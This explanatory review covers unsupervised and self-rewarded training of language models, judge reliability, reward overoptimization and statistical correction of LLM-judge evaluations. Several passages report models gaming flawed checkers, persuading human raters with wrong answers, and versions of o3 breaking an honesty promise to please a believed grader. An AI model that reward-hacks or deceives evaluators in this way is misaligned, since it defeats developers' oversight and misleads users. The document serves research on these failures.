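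Zhao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems and tested it on maths and programming.

| Training reward | School maths | MATH-500 | Writing programs | Predicting program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

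Self-certainty came close to the true answers on maths and did better on programming, which the model had not practised.

Results with Qwen models call for caution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One possible reason is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Random rewards did little for Llama models, but majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, so earlier exposure to the test probably doesn't explain all the gains.

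### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues explain such gains by *sharpening*, which means moving a model's probability towards the responses it already rates highest. A fully sharpened model would always answer question $x$ with

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the model's own rating of response $y$. Sharpening saves the model from having to write many answers and compare them each time. It helps only if the model's ratings track the truth. Methods that filter the model's own samples also need good responses to appear among them.

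He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how this happens with a majority vote. If a share $p_k$ of the model's answers to a question match the majority, a full update raises that share to

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, the two models that added 2975 and 1828 would change as follows.

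| Full updates | Model A answers 4803 | Model B answers 4803 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 82% | 13% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% |

He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority answer's share converges to 100%. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share, and they report experiments supporting both assumptions. The second assumption is too weak to guarantee the result, because the share could rise at every update and still level off below 100%. Real updates move the share only part of the distance shown in the table, so sharpening takes longer than the table indicates.

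For model B, each round makes 3191 more common, so the next vote is even more likely to choose it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the correct answer can disappear in this way. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an outside tool, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

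He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Rise and fall

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five intrinsic rewards. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The other four rewards also helped at first and then did harm, in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers very short, because every extra word lowers it. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

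Tuning the training settings only postponed the decline. Even with the most stable combination the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Several of them, including Zuo, had also developed TTRL, so they knew the method well.

Some models collapsed much sooner than others. Under majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero by update 40 in Llama-3.1-8B and by update 200 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong. In a version of the Qwen model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the share stayed above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which model to train. They say the test needs no labels, but their definition of collapse requires knowing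 which rewards were correct.

Over 600 updates, the model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. It even improved on other maths tests after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorised answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. Another possible reason is that, with methods that compare each reward with the average for that question, the model learns nothing more once all its answers agree, and it can reach that point quickly on 32 problems.

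Programming shows the same rise and fall. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model with four confidence rewards, including self-certainty. The best of them reached 16.6% on a programming test after 30 updates, while training with real software tests reached 15.4% after 100. Scores for all four then levelled off or declined, and the test score with self-certainty fell to 9.3% by update 200. Short answers tended to score higher for confidence, so the models learned to write less, and their responses shrank from about 7,300 word fragments to about 1,000 or fewer.

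Two of Intuitor's developers also worked on this study. In their earlier experiment, training on self-certainty made responses longer and improved programming. That experiment used ordinary base models, which had not yet learned to write long reasoning, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Its main programming run lasted only 50 updates. Any of these differences might explain the better result.

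### Rewards from outside the model's confidence

He et al. contrast intrinsic rewards, which depend on how sure the model is, with rewards that don't. The second kind can come from running a program, testing a proof with a proof checker, or checking which word came next in ordinary text.

A number puzzle illustrates the difference. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard, but checking a solution takes only arithmetic. When the model judged its own solutions, the share of correct rewards dipped around update 200, as the model began to exploit its own judge, and then recovered. Its true success rate kept rising and ended well above that of a model trained on confidence.

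The model was still its own judge, so this experiment shows the benefit of a task that is easy to check and doesn't test a judge with independent knowledge. One of the base models also succeeded with only one of the two wordings of the request to check.

### Why most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

Early in the AIME 2024 run, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers varied widely, so few of them matched a wrong pseudo-label. Suppose a third model calculates 2975 + 1828 eight times, giving 3191 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label is 3191, which is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correct because those six answers are wrong and receive 0.

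*Label error* is the share of questions with a wrong pseudo-label, while *reward error* is the share of answers with a wrong reward. When the pseudo-label is wrong, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, show that the reward error for that question is

$$p_m + p_t,$$

where $p_m$ is the share of answers that match the majority and $p_t$ the share that are truly correct. For the third model this is 2/8, and for model B it is 4/8 + 2/8. Reward error is therefore worst when a model agrees with itself on a mistake, which is also what sharpening produces.

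The 92% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the untrained model solved only 12.9% of the problems. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. And when a pseudo-label is wrong, training encourages only a wrong answer. Correctly giving wrong answers a reward of zero can't by itself explain why the model improved.

### When wrong labels cancel out

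Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Training adds up the changes computed from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the whole model. At typical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

What matters, then, is whether the errors from different questions push in the same direction. If $B$ pushes have a typical size $s$ and an average alignment $\bar{\rho}$, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, their total size is

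$$s\,\sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\bar{\rho}\big)}.$$

If 256 pushes of size 1 are added together, the total is 16 if their directions are unrelated and 256 if they are identical. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the pushes from true answers had an alignment of about 0.022 on questions the majority got right, which gives a total of 41. The errors from majority voting had an alignment of at most 0.0004, so their total is at most about 17, even if every question has an error. As batches get larger, the total from true answers grows faster than the total from errors.

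The researchers tested this in a smaller model by making some rewards wrong, chosen either at random or by a rule based on answer length. The table shows how well the resulting update agreed with the correct one, where 1 means it pointed in the same direction and negative values mean it pointed away from it. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

| Share of rewards made wrong | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
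|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors made the update smaller but did not change its direction. Majority voting on the same model scored 1.00, and its average direction across five models was indistinguishable from the direction given by the true answers. Intuitor's reward scored 0.90 because it favours confident answers on every question.

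In this account, the boy's mistake is dangerous because it is consistent. A model that dropped the units whenever it carried would train itself towards the same faulty rule on every such sum, and a larger batch would not help. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect self-training to fail on widely shared misconceptions, though they did not test this.

Even without such errors, training on majority votes improved accuracy less than training on true answers. Over 20 updates, majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true answers raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the batch in a shorter run did not close the gap, and the cause of the gap is unknown. The errors from successive updates also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. This might contribute to collapse in longer runs,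 but these runs were too short to show whether it does.

### What separates gains from collapse

Proponents and critics mostly disagree about how far the early gains can go. Most of the reported successes come from short runs or small sets of questions, while most of the collapses come from longer training on large sets. The outcome also depends on the starting model, which needs to favour right answers on enough questions and make mistakes that differ from one question to the next.

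Tan and colleagues varied these conditions separately, using arithmetic problems with known answers. For the same total reward error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying rewards closely to the model's own beliefs helped when its majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. They propose letting several different models vote, which improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model method and brought them within 3.6% of those from training with true answers.

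Average accuracy can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while the accuracy of a single answer stayed level or rose. This can happen if a model stops solving problems it used to solve occasionally but becomes more reliable on others. Developers can't detect collapse from the training reward either. They need at least some answers marked by an outside judge to know when to stop training.

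## When does outside feedback correct a blind spot, and when does it fail?

The boy who answered 3191 for 2975 + 1828 needs someone else to mark his sums, but not every marker would help. A classmate with the same faulty rule would mark the answer correct. A teacher who set only sums without carrying would never see the mistake, and a parent who wrote "six out of ten" would tell him something was wrong but not what. If he earned a sweet for every answer marked correct, he might learn to write so illegibly that the marker gave him the benefit of the doubt.

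### What a judge needs

Outside feedback can correct a blind spot only if the judge's errors are independent of the learner's, because a judge won't catch an error it shares. Adding more judges doesn't guarantee independence. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

The judge also has to test the cases the learner gets wrong. For example, a calendar program that ignores leap years will pass any test that uses only dates in 2026.

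In those cases, the judge must be skilled enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training made a model worse when the judge was at most 81% accurate and improved it when the judge was at least 92% accurate. A judge can also become inadequate as the learner improves. In another study, a judge without reference answers caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them got stronger, falling from 68% to 17%.

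Feedback must be specific and prompt enough for the learner to work out which of its actions caused the result, a problem known as *credit assignment*. If one step in a 20-step calculation is wrong, a learner told only that the answer is wrong has to check all 20 steps, unless each step is marked separately. Delay adds more possible causes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. By then, the people on the diet will have changed much else in their lives.

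Finally, the judge has to be hard to game. A marking flaw in a single exam matters only if an answer happens to trigger it, but training rewards answers that trigger the flaw, so they become more common.

A weakness in one of these properties can limit how much the others help. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes of the same kind. The judge sees half of them and recognises 80% of those, and the learner uses 60% of the resulting corrections. That fixes 24 mistakes. If the judge recognised every mistake it saw, the total would rise only to 30.

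### Five judges compared

The table compares five common judges. A *learned reward model* is a neural network that developers train to predict how people would rate an answer.

| Judge | Independent errors | Coverage | Skill | Specific and prompt | How a learner can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical outcome | Yes | Only what the learner tries and someone measures | Accurate about the measured quantity, apart from noise | Often slow, and rarely reveals the cause | Change the measurement without changing what it stands for |
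| Proof checker | Yes | Only formal statements | Almost perfect for the statement as written | Immediate, and often points to the faulty step | Prove a statement that doesn't mean what it should |
| Test suite | If someone else wrote the tests | Only the tested cases | Exact, if the tests are right | Fast, and identifies the failed test | Handle only the tested cases, or alter the tests |
| Human rater | Partly, since people share misconceptions | Whatever the rater has time to check | Depends on expertise and time | Can explain the fault, but slowly | Give persuasive answers |
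| Learned reward model | Less so if it is related to the learner | Any answer, but less reliable for unfamiliar ones | Varies widely | Immediate, but usually one number | Find features that it overrates |

Proof checkers do well on most of these properties, but they can't check whether someone has translated the problem correctly into a formal statement. Lean, a widely used checker, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were empty, so proving them meant nothing, and others were impossible to prove.

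Test suites tend to accept incorrect patches. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a program that searched for loopholes found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Having a language model write more tests did not reliably solve this, because 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

### Experience as the judge

In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it accurate only if it can check that knowledge itself. He was criticising projects in which people typed in facts such as "birds have wings". Those systems could not detect wrong entries, so they could never grow larger than people could monitor. He contrasted the chess program Deep Blue, which relied on a position score that people had tuned, with the backgammon program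 TD-Gammon, which assessed and improved its own score.

In a companion essay, Sutton (2001) describes a robot with a visual chair detector that depends on people to say which objects are chairs. If the robot can also try to sit and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its detector without them. It needs a way to measure success as well as the ability to act, because a robot may have a routine for walking to the lunchroom but no way to tell whether it has arrived.

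Sutton writes about an AI that verifies its own knowledge, but the robot in his example finds out whether it is right when the object supports it or lets it fall. The robot's beliefs about chairs don't affect the result, so in that sense the feedback comes from outside the robot, even though no person is involved.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Developers often train these models on what the paper calls human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton propose *grounded* rewards, which come from an action's consequences. People can still provide these rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted rather than rating the recipe.

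Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, which is more than human raters could have marked.

Silver and Sutton say that human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That seems too strong for tasks where checking is easier than doing, because a rater can recognise a solution they could not have found. The claim is more convincing for a medical treatment or a business plan, whose value may not be apparent until someone tries it.

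Both arguments rely on experience to correct a system's judgments, but developers of AI systems still have to choose which experience counts, a choice natural selection made for animals. A robot that tests chairs by sitting on them will learn to recognise things it can sit on, including sturdy crates. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A drug that slows the heart would improve resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so an accurate measurement can still be a poor proxy for health.

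Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection. In their proposal, users state a goal, a neural network combines measurements into a reward for that goal, and the users' satisfaction then corrects the network. This lets a small amount of human judgement guide a large amount of learning, but the final judge is again a human rater, with the weaknesses in the table. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes the suggestion that making such systems follow human wishes is straightforward.

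### Feedback that does not help

Even accurate feedback can fail to improve performance, or make it worse. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But over a third of the interventions lowered performance. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. Kluger and DeNisi suggested that feedback works less well when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves.

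*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) analysed 994 effects from 435 studies in education. The average effect size was 0.48 after extreme values were excluded, and 17% of all the effects were negative. The benefit depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained.

| Type of feedback | Effects measured | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
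| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Right or wrong, usually with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus help with managing one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

These averages come from different studies, with different pupils and tasks, so feedback may not be the only reason they differ. Published studies also reported larger effects than dissertations did (0.49 against 0.36), which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished. Still, we would expect this pattern from credit assignment, because a punishment shows that something went wrong but leaves the pupil to find out what.

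Language models also make incomplete use of good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten further attempts at each question they got wrong. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, where available, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The models kept their right answers, so their accuracy could not fall.

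Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off below what the researchers estimated the models could have reached by using all the feedback. The best models remained 15% to 25% below that level on AIME 2024 problems and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Detailed explanations did help, raising Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when the feedback indicated only that its answer was wrong.

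Another model sorted the remaining failures of two versions of Claude 3.7 by cause. Depending on the test, it attributed up to 31% of them to poor feedback and 63% to 100% to the models' failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The 100% figure includes AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it is based on few failures.

Jiang and colleagues could not explain why models' errors persisted after feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers were not more resistant to feedback, and neither topic familiarity nor problem length explained the failures. Different models failed on different questions. On multiple-choice tests, models often repeated the same one or two options after being told these were wrong. Making them discard earlier answers reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

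"Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures. No model exceeded 20% on multiplication with unfamiliar rules, even after ten rounds of feedback. A model may accept a correction and still be unable to do the calculation. The experiment also gave feedback only within a conversation, without changing the models. Training changes them, so it can teach skills that an explanation can't, but it also gives them many more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes.

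### Random mistakes and mistakes a learner can find

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful in training. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, with a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts. Right answers then earn $1-b$ on average and wrong ones $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

Training depends on this difference. If $J$ is positive, right answers receive more reward and become more common, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing useful. If it is negative, training favours wrong answers. The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected.

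| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules comparing answers with a key | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The fixed rules fail mainly because they can reject an answer such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". The reward model's figures come from a different set of answers, so its position in the table is approximate.

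Models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But the formula leaves out important differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. The kind of error also matters. In a programming experiment, training with a correct judge led to a score of 20.8. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the judge mostly rejected right answers and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones.

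Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Researchers trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer starting with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because using it increases reward only if the model's other answers are rewarded less than half the time.

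The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. One AI judge tended to approve answers that began as if reasoning would follow. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining that judge on the tricks prevented these collapses, but a new search still found text that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

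By contrast, one set of weak software tests raised a model's training reward by about 8 points without changing its accuracy on other problems. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model did not learn to produce more of them, even after 800 updates.

A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. A judge that wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000 can be worse than one that makes random mistakes on a fifth of answers, if the model can learn to give that wrongly accepted answer every time. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

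### How pressure turns a good judge into a bad one

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then used the imitations' scores to select answers or to train a model that writes them. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

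When they simply picked the answer with the highest score, the true score approximately followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection moves the model's answers from its usual ones. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from more makes the result worse. This is the optimizer's curse in a severe form, since choosing harder lowers the true value as well as inflating the estimate.

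Human evaluators can be misled in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human preferences, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers had not asked the models to mislead anyone, but persuasive wrong answers had earned rewards, just as "Thought Process:" had.

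### Models that work out what the grader wants

A model can find a judge's flaws by trial and error, but a more capable one can also reason about what the judge will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one example, a user asked a model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number to get the reward.

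A reward-seeker and a model that shares the developer's aim behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues distinguished them in three steps.

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. For the other, they said the reverse.
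2. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
3. They compared how often the copies broke the promise. A large difference in the grader's favour means that beliefs about the grader drive the model's behaviour.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which did not include safety training.

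| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The average over 14 programming tests, where the documents described coding-style preferences, showed a similar trend. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences and didn't mention the grader, behaviour changed little during training, so the models had not simply become better at following any preference they had read about.

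Learning to cheat strengthened the effect. The researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flawed tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results come from one o3 training run and one family of cheating models, and the trend in o3 was stronger on some tests than on others. They don't show how a released model would behave after safety training. But Højmark and colleagues point out that such training could fail to remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score highly there too.

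The usual remedy for a gap in a judge's coverage is to train on more kinds of task, but theory suggests this can encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a model has 10,000 practice attempts. If these are split among ten kinds of task, it gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to develop a separate habit for every kind. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it gets only ten at each, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts.

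*Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. More variety could still help if some of the added tasks reward pleasing the grader differently from doing what the developer wants. But to build such tasks, developers need a judge that can tell the two apart.

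## How much outside feedback is needed, and where should it be spent?

Language models can mark answers much more cheaply than experts, but their marks contain errors. A few hundred expert marks, which researchers call true labels, can correct the overall score, provided the experts mark a random sample of the answers.

### Correcting a cheap judge

Suppose a language model acting as judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark another 200 answers from the same source and accept 70% of them, while the judge passes 82%. The judge's pass rate on those 200 is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80 − 12 = 68%. This is lower than the experts' 70% because the judge passed slightly more of the 200 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better.

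Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $Y$ the expert's. The first sum covers the $N$ answers that only the judge marked, and the second covers the $n$ answers that both marked. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the second term measures the bias.

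The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its verdicts. With few experts and many cheap verdicts, the first term matters most. It depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree, so two judges with the same 12-point bias can differ greatly in value.

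| Judge's mistakes on the 200 answers | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|
| Passes 24 bad answers, rejects no good ones | ±4.6 |
| Passes 34 bad answers, rejects 10 good ones | ±6.3 |
| No judge, experts' marks only | ±6.4 |

To match the first judge's precision, experts working alone would have to mark about 386 answers instead of 200. Even if the first judge marked a million answers, the margin would shrink only from 4.6 to 4.5 points. The second judge saves the experts almost no marking, and a judge that made even more mistakes would add more noise than it removed. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) deals with this by using the data to set how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

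The method fails if the experts' sample isn't random. Companies, for example, often have people review the conversations that drew a complaint. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this kind of sampling with conversations whose users had rated every response, making rejected responses about twice as likely to enter the sample. The resulting error in estimated average satisfaction did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference did not fix this, because the judge's errors on the sampled responses differ from its errors on the rest. Unequal sampling is harmless if the evaluator knows each response's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

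The judge also must not be trained on the labels used to measure its errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing training data in this way made the confidence intervals too narrow.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels at the frontier

Developers most want cheap judging for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. When they are, judging without true labels can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 others, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 others. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85, although A got 85 right and B got 95.

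| | True score | Answers matching the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

When a model correctly answers a question that its judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the judge therefore gives better models lower scores whenever the models are right on every yes/no question the judge gets right. It also shows that a judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time can misstate a model's score by up to 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points.

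True labels can remove the bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels the judge can then save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the best unbiased correction still needs a share

$$1 - \rho^2$$

of the labels that experts would need on their own. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can't save more than half the labels. "No more accurate" here means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers.

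As models improve, their errors become rarer, so a judge must be more accurate for its rejections to be reliable. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. In the best case, it rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones, so half its rejections are false alarms. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 true labels used with the judge are as informative as 180 without it.

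The limit applies to pass-or-fail scoring and assumes that the judge's verdicts tend to agree with the truth. The assumption is needed because anyone who knew that a judge was always wrong could reverse its verdicts and get every answer right. The limit doesn't apply when a strong judge marks a weaker model. Even so, in the example of the 200 answers, the first judge only about halved the number of labels needed, though it was right 88% of the time about a model that was right 70% of the time. Dorner and colleagues saw larger savings in their experiments only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

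An evaluator can sometimes get a more accurate estimate by accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the judge catches bad answers and how often it wrongly flags good ones, and restricts both rates to a plausible range. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. However, estimating a judge's error rates also requires labels. In *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), every practical method for certifying that a model's failure rate was low enough performed worse than an ideal version that knew those rates exactly.

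### When the data can't reveal a judge's bias

Many evaluators try to correct a judge's bias with no true labels at all. If a judge compares answers in pairs and long answers keep winning, for instance, they estimate its liking for length and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the comparisons contain no information about how much to subtract. In the usual model, the chance that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on

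$$(\theta_a + c\,x_a) - (\theta_b + c\,x_b),$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards length. If long answers are truly one point better and the judge is unbiased, the verdicts will look exactly as they would if all answers were equally good and the judge had a bias of 1. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, every split between quality and bias fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

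Statistical software will still report a corrected score, but it depends on the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helped on a test whose designers had made bad answers look appealing, but hurt on two others where better answers tended to be longer.

Evaluators can test whether presentation sways a judge by having it compare a short and a long version of the same content, since any preference must then come from the presentation. They can also use true labels for a few answers to check whether correcting for this effect improves the ranking. With at least ten labels, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, though Xu and colleagues say the true rate of harmful approvals could be as high as 6%. Bias towards whichever answer comes first is easier to measure, because swapping the order reveals it.

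### Finding faults nobody suspects

Estimating a model's average score takes fewer labels than finding its rare faults. If a fault affects a share $q$ of cases, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/q$.

| Share of cases with the fault | Random checks for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
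| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

With the 200 expert marks in the earlier example, there is a 13% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of cases. These figures assume that the judge recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the judge recognises it only half the time, it takes twice as many checks to have the same chance of finding it. And seeing a fault once may not be enough to identify the pattern behind it.

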